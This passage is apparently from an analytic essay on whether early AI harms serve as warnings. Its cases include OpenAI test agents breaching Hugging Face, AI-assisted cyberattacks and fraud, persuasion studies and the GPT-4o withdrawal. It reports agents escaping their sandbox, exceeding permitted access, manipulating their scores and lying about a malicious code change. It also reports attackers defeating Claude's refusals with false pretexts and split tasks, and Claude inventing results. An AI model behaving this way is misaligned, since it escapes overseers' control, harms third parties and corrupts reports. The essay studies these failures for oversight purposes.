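Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing company Apollo Research, called the breach "a wake-up call to take loss of control seriously" in comments to Fortune (2026). His reasons were that no human was directing the agents, nobody intended the attack and the harm was real. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported that experts saw major gaps in safety, security, monitoring and alignment.

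Other commentators blamed OpenAI's inadequate precautions. Scientific American interviewed two outside specialists, Saxe and Casper, soon after the news broke. Saxe thought the company should probably have isolated the test completely, though he acknowledged that he did not know the details. Casper said the test seemed "not particularly well sandboxed and not particularly well monitored". The writer Cal Newport goes further. He sees no "rogue" agent, because ExploitGym exists to test whether AI can get past restrictions and hack into servers, and he considers OpenAI's sloppiness the real issue.

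The later reports support the criticism of OpenAI. The company already monitored its models' written reasoning in much of its other work, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

But weak isolation explains only how the agents got out, not why they tried to or why they went on to attack another company. As KQED put it, OpenAI told the models to hack but did not tell them "to leave the building". Newport's argument also cannot explain the May incident, in which an agent attacked OpenAI's server to finish a spreadsheet. Platformer sensibly points out that AI companies can be responsible for what their models do without fully controlling them. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) cites researchers who say that better security alone will not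 prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

Part of the disagreement is about words. Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face* cites experts who say that the models were pursuing a goal humans had given them, in ways nobody had anticipated. That is a fair description, but it also fits misalignment, which includes unintended methods as well as unintended goals. The experts' point does limit what the breach can prove. Nothing in either investigation suggests that the agents had a plan beyond the test or wanted power for its own sake. Some lost sight of their assigned tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group, but the group was still trying to pass ExploitGym.

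The breach nevertheless matches Carlsmith's description of a warning shot quite closely. The agents escaped from their test environment, used resources without permission and worked hard to manipulate their own scores. One of them also submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and lied about it by labelling it temporary diagnostics.

The breach also suggests that the range between a harmless AI and an uncatchable one is wider than Kokotajlo thought. These agents could find and combine flaws that no human had reported, yet they crashed the server they depended on and left records of nearly everything they did. They were not attempting a takeover, so we can't infer from their behaviour whether a system with larger ambitions would wait.

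### An early warning, noticed late

This case is encouraging for anyone hoping that early harms will reveal misalignment in time. The damage was small. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or software, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. Investigators also got an unusually complete record of misaligned behaviour, including the agents' statements that they were breaking the rules.

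OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" and shut down the research model. It also paused part of the training of its upcoming models, and its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold in late August. Much of its research must now include monitoring of models' written reasoning. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

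The case is less encouraging about how quickly such warnings are understood. An OpenAI team saw the message board and the forbidden internet access more than six weeks before agents ran their first command at Hugging Face, and the June 27 alert came two weeks before that command. After the outage in July, the company treated the problem mainly as a server fault, which it fixed before restarting the same test. OpenAI had every relevant log, but it still took about eight weeks, from the first sighting in late May to July 20, to understand the problem properly. Governments and the public have much less information.

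Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, writes that AI developers had long expected an incident like this. According to The Stack, an OpenAI engineer, Abhishek Bhardwaj, told a conference that models might try to take full control of a system in an "overzealous" attempt to help. People at the company therefore knew about the general danger, but the staff who looked at the alert in June did not recognise it as an example of that danger.

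Luck also played a part. Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did. OpenAI's alarm went off nearly a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended, because agents had moved on to OpenAI's own systems. Hobbhahn told Scientific American that OpenAI was lucky the breach had hit another AI company. Hugging Face was already using AI to look for suspicious activity, and when the safeguards on commercial models blocked its attempts to analyse the attack, it had the skill and equipment to run an open model itself. A hospital or a small manufacturer might not have noticed the intrusion or realised that the intruder was an AI.

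### What the test implies for deployed models

OpenAI ran the test without many of the protections of its public products because it was measuring the most that its models could do. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* stresses that the breach therefore reflects the upper limit of the models' capabilities, not their normal behaviour. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the public ChatGPT's software and standing instructions. In preliminary experiments, a second model that reviews risky actions would also have flagged most of the dangerous steps in every run that OpenAI checked.

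These are good reasons not to expect the same thing from an ordinary chatbot, but a 100-fold reduction can still leave many attacks if there are enough attempts. Suppose that, without safeguards, 5% of very hard tasks led an agent to attack something it shouldn't. A 100-fold reduction would lower the rate to 0.05%, and a million such tasks would still produce 500 attacks. The 5% is invented, and most everyday tasks are neither impossible nor about hacking. OpenAI also measured the reduction on the same test that had caused the trouble, so it may be larger or smaller elsewhere.

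The comparison also suggests that the safeguards restrain the model's tendency to misbehave without removing it. GPT-5.6 Sol was publicly available with its safeguards in place at the time of the breach. In the test without them, its agents repeated one of the attacks on Hugging Face and copied private data into a public dataset. Businesses that build their own agents on a public model may write weaker instructions than OpenAI does, or leave out the reviewing model to save money.

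AI companies routinely work with models that have reduced safeguards. They train and test their most capable models before finishing the protections needed for release, and they never release some models, including the one that led the attack. The breach is therefore stronger evidence about risk during development than about risk from public products. This matters for the hopeful argument because the earliest signs of misalignment are likely to appear where outsiders cannot see them.

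### Related incidents in 2026

OpenAI's investigation found other cases. On May 26, six weeks before the main attack, agents in an unrelated experiment had used exposed login tokens to set up a repository on Hugging Face. In July, the company disclosed that its models had entered a few accounts on other services during other tests. The attack on OpenAI's own systems on July 19 involved a different internal model, from the same family as GPT-6 Astra but with different later training. This model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator control of the package server.

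The problem extended beyond OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues mention reports that other companies' agents also improvised message boards. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 cases in which agents built by large developers defied what their users wanted, escaped from tests or invented results. These cases make it harder to dismiss the breach as a freak event, but their rate is unknown because nobody has published how many runs went as intended.

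METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. It argues that these researchers should be able to run the models involved and examine the training data. Wijk and colleagues could not run the research model, and its training was outside their remit, so the explanation of where its behaviour came from still depends on what OpenAI has said.

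## Cyberattacks and fraud: who notices, and what they blame

OpenAI could eventually explain the Hugging Face breach because the agents had run on its computers and left records. In most AI-assisted crimes, a person misuses the AI, and the evidence is split among several people who rarely share it. The victim sees missing money or a locked account. An investigator may find scripts and odd network traffic. The company that supplies the AI model may have the attacker's requests. The public learns only what the others publish.

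The AI's role can go unrecorded at any of these stages. Victims usually can't tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote a convincing email, and they have more urgent problems to deal with. Investigators mainly want to know how the intruder got in, which seldom depends on who or what wrote the code. They can sometimes infer from an intruder's behaviour that AI was used. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) lists fast decisions, rapid changes to failed requests and the use of newly discovered credentials as signs. These suggest an AI agent but do not identify the model or the person who deployed it.

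A model provider is best placed to notice attackers using AI, but it can only see how its own model is used. An attacker can split a job between several companies' models so that no company sees the whole job. If the attacker buys resold access, the provider's records lead to the wrong customer. If the attacker uses an open model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, there may be no provider with any records.

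Tracing the person responsible also gets harder when a few people run many agents. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) illustrates this with Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. About 17,000 people were behind its 1.5 million accounts, an average of nearly ninety each.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

A provider found the best-documented case of misuse in its own records. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and used it to target roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

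Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this sort of work, but the attackers got round the training. They told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing their clients' defences. Their system also broke each intrusion into small jobs that looked harmless on their own, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked.

Claude mapped the targets' networks, searched for flaws and wrote code to exploit them. It then waited for a human to approve the attack. In one example, Claude's work up to this point took one to four hours, and the human operator's took two to ten minutes. Once inside, Claude collected passwords, worked out what each one opened, searched databases and sorted the stolen material by its value to an intelligence service. The operators reviewed the results and chose what to take.

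Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, but people made nearly all the important decisions. They picked the targets, authorised the move from scouting to attack and decided which data to steal. The campaign is therefore strong evidence of what AI can do for a spy agency and of how easily a false story could defeat Claude's safeguards. It is much weaker evidence of misalignment, because Claude was largely doing what its users wanted.

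The one exception was that, according to Anthropic, Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting credentials that did not work. The attackers had to check everything, which slowed them down. Nobody had asked for invented results, but they could have been mistakes, which Carlsmith's definition of a warning shot excludes.

The attack's length and intensity eventually revealed it. At the attack's peak, Claude received thousands of requests, often several a second, faster than any human could type. Anthropic spent ten days tracing the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims and the authorities. It confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions and named none of the victims.

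Almost everything the public knows about the AI's role therefore comes from one company, which happened to be looking and chose to publish. The attackers mostly used free, widely available hacking tools. If they had also run an open model on their own machines, a victim might still have suspected China but would have had much less reason to suspect AI.

### The breach of Mexican government agencies

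In the Mexican case, the evidence came from Gambit Security, an outside firm that recovered a large set of the attackers' materials. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reported Gambit's first findings in February. An unknown user had told Claude in Spanish to act as an elite hacker, find flaws in government networks and automate the theft of data. The stolen data totaled 150 gigabytes and included documents related to 195 million taxpayer records.

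The February account of the attacks described one user and about a month of activity, but Gambit later learned more. According to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*, a small group had used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 against nine agencies between December 2025 and mid-February 2026.

The attackers also broke into a water and drainage utility in Monterrey. Dragos, an industrial security firm, reviewed more than 350 of the recovered files, mostly AI-generated scripts and logs of exchanges with the models. According to VPNCentral's *Hackers used Claude AI to identify OT systems*, Claude did most of the technical work, while GPT models processed the stolen data and wrote it up in Spanish. Dragos concluded that AI had made familiar methods faster and easier but had not created any new way to attack industrial equipment.

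This case did enter the public record as evidence about AI. OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026) is an entry in an international database of AI incidents, which lists the breach because the attackers used an AI system to carry it out. But the classification was possible only because investigators had the attackers' scripts and chat logs. Without those records, the breach would have looked like an ordinary data theft.

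### The attacks on water utilities

In late July 2026, hackers tampered with the controllers that run pumps and valves at more than 30 municipal water systems in Minnesota. The FBI confirmed similar attacks in at least seven states. In Braham, a town of about 1,700 people, a pump stopped working, and staff took a couple of hours to restore the flow by hand, as McLaughlin reports in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026). Some places told residents to boil their water.

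Hardly anyone blamed AI for the cyberattacks reported in several states. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Several states report cyberattacks as spy agencies suspect Iran is targeting water* (2026) reported that US intelligence officials thought Iran was probably responsible, though they had not reached a firm conclusion. President Trump blamed Minnesota's government, which he called "grossly incompetent". Governor Tim Walz blamed Iran and Trump. Security specialists pointed to controllers that were open to the internet with weak passwords or none, in an industry that had successfully resisted regulation.

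Jake Braun, a former White House cybersecurity official, told McLaughlin that the attacks looked like "a shot across the bow from Iran". Yudkowsky had used the same metaphor for warnings about AI, but Braun was describing a country at war with the United States. McLaughlin's report mentions AI mainly as a defence. With funding from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, Braun's organisation is working with Vanderbilt University to train AI agents to protect water systems.

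A possible link to AI emerged in August, when five US agencies (the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned that hackers were using AI-generated scripts, disguised as ordinary monitoring tools, against controllers made by Siemens. Sabin, in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (2026), connected this warning to the water attacks and said the device had played a key role in them. However, The Philadelphia Inquirer had reported that the July attackers targeted controllers made by a different company, Rockwell Automation. The agencies also described reconnaissance and preparation, not a completed attack.

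AI's part in the Minnesota attacks therefore remains unconfirmed, although the August warning shows that someone was using AI to prepare attacks on similar equipment. Even proof that AI had helped in July might not have changed many minds, because an attacker hardly needs AI to guess a factory-set password.

### The warnings of autumn 2026

US agencies warned repeatedly about AI-assisted attacks that autumn. Their warnings are good evidence that something changed, but none measures how many attacks used AI or how many would have failed without it. Agencies can also report only the attacks they recognise, so their warnings may leave out skilled intruders who hide their tools.

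The FBI's warning of December 5 describes cyberattack campaigns since at least October against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors around the world. It focuses on ARTEX, an AI tool for testing computer defences, which attackers had repurposed. The FBI does not identify the victims or say how many there were. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA said only that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. Skinner also explains that the notice uses "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because a presidential order requires agencies to do so. The term could easily mislead readers about what sort of system was involved.

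Counting copies of the tool would not settle the matter. The code-hosting site GitHub removed ARTEX on October 8, but ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a search that found 8,427 of its control panels exposed on the internet between June and late November, 7,596 of them first seen after the removal. Some of the panels belonged to researchers and professional testers, and people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks.

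### Fraud and the problem of private losses

Fraud is even harder to trace, because the evidence is often a private conversation with the victim. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received just over a million complaints from the public for 2025, with nearly $21 billion in losses. About 22,000 of the complaints (roughly 2%) involved AI, and they accounted for about $893 million of the losses (roughly 4%).

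Because the centre works from victims' accounts, it can count AI only where a complaint contains some sign of it. If criminals committed 10,000 frauds with AI's help, one victim in five complained, and a quarter of those complaints mentioned AI, the official total would be 500. If news coverage then made people more suspicious, so that half of the complaints mentioned AI, the total would double to 1,000 with no increase in crime. If the fakes improved and only a tenth mentioned AI, the total would fall to 200. These numbers are invented, but the real total also depends on how many victims complain and how many of them mention AI. It can also include frauds that victims wrongly blame on AI.

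AI's role in a fraud against the engineering firm Arup is unusually clear because an employee saw the fake. In early 2024, the employee, who worked in Hong Kong, received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. The employee was suspicious at first, but then joined a video call with deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people) that looked and sounded like the finance chief and several colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers worth about HK$200 million (roughly US$25 million) and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office. Hong Kong police described the case in February without naming the company, and Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim.

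The police could recognise AI's part in the fraud because nothing else explained how the employee had seen colleagues who were never on the call. A chatbot that writes a fraudster's emails leaves much less evidence of its involvement, since people have always been able to write deceptive emails. The most recognisable AI frauds are therefore likely to be over-represented in what the public hears about.

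Even when victims correctly identify the cause, their losses rarely become a public event. Victims find out on different days, many keep quiet out of embarrassment or to protect their business, and banks and insurers handle each case separately. By contrast, when criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline in 2021, the company stopped pumping fuel and drivers queued at petrol stations across the southeastern United States. Colonial paid a ransom of $4.4 million, about a two-hundredth of the AI-related losses that Americans reported in 2025, yet the White House became involved. Everyone could see the queues and knew that others could see them too, and private losses don't create that kind of common knowledge, however large their total.

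### How cyberattacks and fraud score as warnings

The table gives grades for both kinds of misuse on the eight criteria for an effective warning shot. The grades are judgements based on the record up to early December 2026.

| Criterion | AI-assisted cyberattacks | AI-assisted fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Yes, they already happen | Yes, it already happens |
| Timely | Yes | Yes |
| Visceral | Only when an essential service stops | Rarely, except for the victims |
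| Sudden | Sometimes | No, losses build up gradually |
| Unexpected | Mostly no, after years of official warnings | Mostly no, though a convincing deepfake can still shock |
| Attribution | Uncertain, and often dependent on a provider's records | Weak, except for obvious deepfakes |
| Backlash | Weak, because attacks increase demand for defensive AI | Weak, because people blame fraudsters and banks |
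| Response availability | Yes for better security, much less for limits on AI | Yes for payment checks, much less for limits on AI |

A severe enough cyberattack would change some of these grades. If hackers used AI to cut off a large city's electricity for a week, the event would be visceral and sudden, and probably unexpected. It would not necessarily score better on attribution or backlash. Investigators might need months to establish what the AI had done, and if a hostile state was responsible, the first political question would be how to retaliate. Fraud could not score as high even if the total grew, because the harm would still consist of separate losses.

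### Why the blame goes elsewhere

A cyberattack usually has several causes. If AI did help with an attack like the one on Braham, the attack also needed an attacker with a motive, a controller open to the internet and an unchanged password, as well as a script written by a model. Removing any one of these might have prevented the harm, so each can fairly be called a cause. People tend to blame the cause they already know how to deal with, so police pursue criminals, governments threaten foreign states and engineers change passwords.

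The AI's contribution is also hard to prove because it depends on what the attacker could have done without it. Specialists told Sabin that AI had not fundamentally changed how hackers break into industrial systems. With its help, hackers need less time and expertise to study specialised equipment. That may decide whether a less skilled attacker succeeds, but an investigator who examines one damaged controller will see an old weakness.

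Some of this blame is correct, and the public would be wrong to blame AI for every password theft. But a real case of misalignment can look the same to outsiders, as the Hugging Face breach did until OpenAI came forward.

Policy has responded to what people blamed. *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) reported that by August 20 the water attacks had increased support for stricter oversight of utilities and more funding for them. Both are sensible responses to weak security and would be just as sensible if AI did not exist.

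### The case for defensive AI

AI developers can respond to misuse by pointing out that the same models help defenders. At the end of its report on the espionage campaign, Anthropic asks why it should keep releasing models that hackers can use in this way, and answers that the same abilities are "crucial for cyber defense". It notes that its own investigators used Claude to analyse the huge amount of data from the case.

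Anthropic acted on this reasoning in April 2026, when it withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It first gave access to organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe this rationale as "defenders-first". Anthropic extended access to another 150 organisations in June.

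The argument spread well beyond Anthropic. In June, an international alliance of intelligence agencies warned that AI able to overwhelm government and business defences was months away (Regan, *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years*, 2026). In August, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft and dozens of others signed an open letter describing a "limited window" for strengthening defences (CBS News, *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*, 2026). The FBI's December advice included automatic containment of attacks as well as human approval of payments (Constantin, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, 2026).

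Defenders have good reasons to use AI. Nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so a defender who refuses to use AI may fall behind attackers. A defender who finds a flaw first can have it repaired for every user, and a human team cannot easily keep up with an intruder that acts several times a second.

But the companies making the argument also sell the models, and finding a flaw doesn't fix it. A former technology chief for the city of Waco told McLaughlin that the small computers in water plants can't be updated on demand, because the manufacturer must certify each repair and the plant may have to shut down. Sometimes no repair exists. Defensive agents may also need broad access to the systems they protect, which would make a misaligned agent unusually dangerous.

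This remedy works against the hope that early harms will slow AI development, because each attack becomes a reason to build and deploy more AI. It still has some value against misalignment. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face through exposed credentials and software flaws, and better defences would hinder the next group of agents whether or not a human had sent it. Governments could therefore end up better protected against misaligned AI without having recognised it as a problem.

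### Whether ordinary controls are enough

Many security specialists think they can manage the danger with methods they already have. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) collects some of their views, though it mostly concerns agents that escape their developers' control. Matt Hartman, a former senior official at CISA, recommends monitoring agents, limiting their permissions and detecting unusual behaviour, and accepts some loss of speed and capability. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne complains that people are using cybersecurity as an excuse for "AI doomer arguments" when they should be strengthening their systems.

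Some experimental evidence supports this confidence. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview could complete a simulated 32-step network intrusion, which no earlier model had managed. But Csernatoni and Pawlak report that it struggled against a network with strong protections and active defenders. That result is from the first half of 2026, and more capable models have appeared since.

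The specialists are also sceptical of the most dramatic predictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Ciaran Martin, who used to run the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called this "not a credible warning" because Amodei did not explain how the swarm would break in, persist or evade the police. Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, wrote that Anthropic's best models had no chance of copying themselves and running in the wild, because they need machines found almost only in data centres.

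Martin's demand for a mechanism is reasonable, because a warning without one is easy to dismiss. Tait's point applies to fewer cases than it seems to. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while running on OpenAI's own hardware, so they didn't need to copy themselves. Smaller open models also need much less equipment, although they are less capable.

The larger weakness in the specialists' case is that controls protect only the organisations that use them. About 420 of America's roughly 151,000 water plants belong to the industry's main group for sharing threat information, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The Environmental Protection Agency tried to require cybersecurity checks at water utilities in 2023, but withdrew the rule after three states and some industry groups sued. Rob Lee, the head of Dragos, told McLaughlin that fixing the problem would take leadership from senior officials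 willing to ask people for slightly higher bills, and he did not think another attack would bring that about.

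## Persuasion: a harm that can weaken the response to it

When the pump in Braham stopped, everyone involved could see that something was wrong, but a person whose mind a chatbot has changed sees no damage. They have a new opinion and some reasons for it, just as they would if they had learned something true. Sometimes they have, so a changed mind is not by itself evidence of harm. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites nine trials in which conversations with AI made people less likely to believe conspiracy theories.

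The effects are also spread thinly. Suppose chatbots changed the minds of one voter in a hundred about whether to regulate AI. Among 10 million voters, that is 100,000 votes, enough to decide a close result. But a poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points and would miss the change. To distinguish a one-point shift from chance, pollsters would need to survey about 19,000 people before it and another 19,000 after, and they still couldn't tell whether chatbots had caused it.

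The worst problem is that persuasion can alter the judgement people need to respond to a warning. A fraud victim still thinks fraud is bad, but someone persuaded that AI companies have everything under control will probably take the next Hugging Face breach for a server fault. Persuasion about AI would weaken the third and fourth claims in the chain of five, because people would be less likely to see a harm as a sign of worse to come and less likely to support a response.

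### What chatbots achieve in experiments

The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), drew on 76,977 responses from British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 AI models for about nine minutes, then rated it again. The average persuasive conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points relative to a control group. The researchers estimate that a model using all the best methods at once would move opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start.

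Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average. Using facts, or what looked like facts, had a much larger effect. A model told simply to be persuasive moved people 8.3 points, and one told to supply facts and evidence moved them 10.6.

Accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. About 16% of the checkable claims in an average conversation were inaccurate, compared with 30% in the most persuasive conversations. One version of GPT-4o was accurate only 62% of the time when told to rely on information, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods were probably a by-product, because a model told to make things up was no more persuasive. In the Science News article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, David Rand, one of the researchers, said that a model that needs a million facts will eventually run out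 of good ones.

Limits on frontier models would not contain this ability. Hackenburg and colleagues paired a small open model with a second model that picked the most promising of at least 12 possible replies. The small model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o.

Real elections are a harder test, because voters already have firm views of the candidates. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) summarises a 2025 study of such elections by Lin and colleagues. Before the 2024 US presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2–3 points out of 100, which is more than political advertising usually achieves. Science News reports that before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the shift was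 about 10 points among people who had preferred someone else. Few of the Americans changed how they planned to vote, though, because they felt warmer towards the other candidate without thinking any worse of their own.

The most demanding comparison with people is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which used 18,978 conversations to compare AI with ordinary people, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI beat them by 4.6 points. When 43 of them returned after practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, it still won by 4.1 points.

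The debaters were as persuasive as the AI only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater. Normally it sent 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. Its advantage therefore seems to come from how much it can say. People were also poor judges of whether its claims were true. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people who had heard a larger share of false claims were hardly any more likely to feel that their partner had lied.

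A changed opinion has little effect if nobody acts on it, so Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, they had AI models talk with British adults about real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. In two experiments, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. Most of the increase came from people who already agreed with the petition. Getting supporters to act is easier than winning over opponents, and may be more useful to anyone organising a campaign.

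All these effects fade. In the 2025 *Science* study, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and about a third remained in the study of voters. The contest with the debaters had the longest follow-up, 5 to 10 months later. By then the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its human rivals' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level the researchers could not detect.

### Eight weeks with a persuasive assistant

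The participants in these experiments had agreed to talk about whatever subject the researchers set. Many could have left after two exchanges without losing their fee, yet they stayed for seven on average, which suggests that they were interested. But most people never start such a conversation. In late September 2026, elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of Americans' conversations with Claude, and people asked for advice on how to vote in about 0.01%.

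Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built their own chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly changed its instructions for some participants. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot argued against these users' views of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the topic fit naturally into a conversation. Another group used an unmodified chatbot for the same period and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

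The single open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, and the eight weeks of hints moved them by 0.034. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, those effects are equivalent to shifts of 21 percentage points and 1 percentage point. Even with 2,566 people and a proper control group, the researchers could not distinguish the one-point shift from zero.

One reason is that the chatbot had few opportunities to raise the subject. After five weeks, only a third of the users had encountered it, so the researchers added an economics story and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even then, 40% never encountered it. The hints were also weak. People whose habits gave the chatbot more opportunities received more than twice as many arguments but were no more persuaded. A typical hint was 54 words long, compared with 212 words of argument in the open conversation.

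Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that tried this would lose some customers and gain very little influence. If it pushed harder, more people would notice the bias, as they did in May 2025 when Elon Musk's chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball.

This is the best evidence against the more alarming forecasts, though it doesn't rule them out. The researchers kept the hints gentle, and participants knew they were in a study. They also used the chatbot for only four weeks, whereas some people have confided in one for years. In a side experiment, however, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that quietly favoured it. Opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and more than half of that shift remained three weeks later.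 A slanted chatbot can therefore shift opinions a fair amount once users bring up a subject, as they do when they ask whether AI is dangerous.

Telling people that a chatbot's advice is slanted may not help much. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), shoppers chose a sponsored product about 61% of the time when a chatbot promoted it. With a "Sponsored" label and a warning beforehand, they chose it 55.5% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

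### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who had not agreed to take part. They ran accounts that posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. People there post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a symbol called a delta to anyone who changes their mind. According to the researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), one model wrote 16 possible replies, another picked the best, and the account waited about 15 minutes before posting so that it would look human.

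AI comments tailored to a guess at the poster's age, sex and politics earned deltas 18% of the time, compared with 17% for untailored AI comments and about 3% for human comments. This comparison somewhat overstates the AI's advantage. The researchers discarded more than half of the posts they answered because the posts were later deleted, and the AI wrote 16 drafts of each comment, which few human commenters do. Awarding a delta is also a courtesy on a forum whose members come to hear the other side, so it may not mean a lasting change of view.

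Some of the comments used invented life stories. *META*, by the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025), lists an account that posed as a male survivor of statutory rape and another that posed as a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers note in their draft that in four months no member suggested that an AI had written these comments. Reddit had removed some of the accounts for breaking its rules, but it told 404 Media that it had not known about the experiment (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*).

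The moderators found out because the researchers wrote to them in March 2025, as their ethics approval required. The moderators told the members in late April, and the reaction was furious. An information scientist quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) called the experiment one of the worst breaches of research ethics she had ever seen. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning.

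People could therefore be alarmed once they knew, but they depended on the persuaders to tell them. A foreign intelligence service or a fraudster would not have written to the moderators. Public chatbots are easier to check, because anything that persuades a user has to appear in the text. Velez and colleagues suggest that auditors regularly ask a chatbot the same questions and look for new political slants. Such an audit would not have caught the Zurich accounts, which looked like those of any other forum members.

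### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

People can also become attached to an AI model and defend it without any attempt to persuade them. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on August 7, 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. Willison (2025) wrote in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that losing the older model was the biggest complaint about the launch. By August 10, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to bring GPT-4o back.

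Many of the complaints were about work. Altman said it had been "a mistake" to remove models suddenly when people relied on them in their routines. Other complaints read like grief. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a user who said that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the protest, describes users who had named their chatbot and believed that it existed only in that model. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* quotes Altman as saying that such attachment "feels different and stronger" than people's attachment to earlier technology.

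Withdrawing a model is one of the simplest safety measures a developer has, but public pressure reversed OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o within days. There is no sign that GPT-4o planned this; customers objected because they liked the product. The research model behind the Hugging Face breach had no customers to object when OpenAI shut it down. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal, which makes their attachment a safety concern.

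OpenAI still retired GPT-4o in February 2026, although people posted thousands of messages about it in the chat during a live interview with Altman (Fortune, 2026). The reversal in August was also easy for OpenAI, because nobody had told it that the model was dangerous. The case shows that users can delay a popular model's retirement by about six months, but it is weak evidence about what a company would do if keeping the model meant a serious risk.

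### From changed minds to power

The pessimists claim that an AI system could turn influence over people into power, either by delaying regulation or by gaining human helpers. Both routes depend on several things going right for the system.

| Step | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| People talk with the AI about the subject at length | Weak for politics, which few users raise; clear for users who treat a chatbot as a companion |
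| The conversation changes their view | Strong in paid experiments; very small in the eight-week trial |
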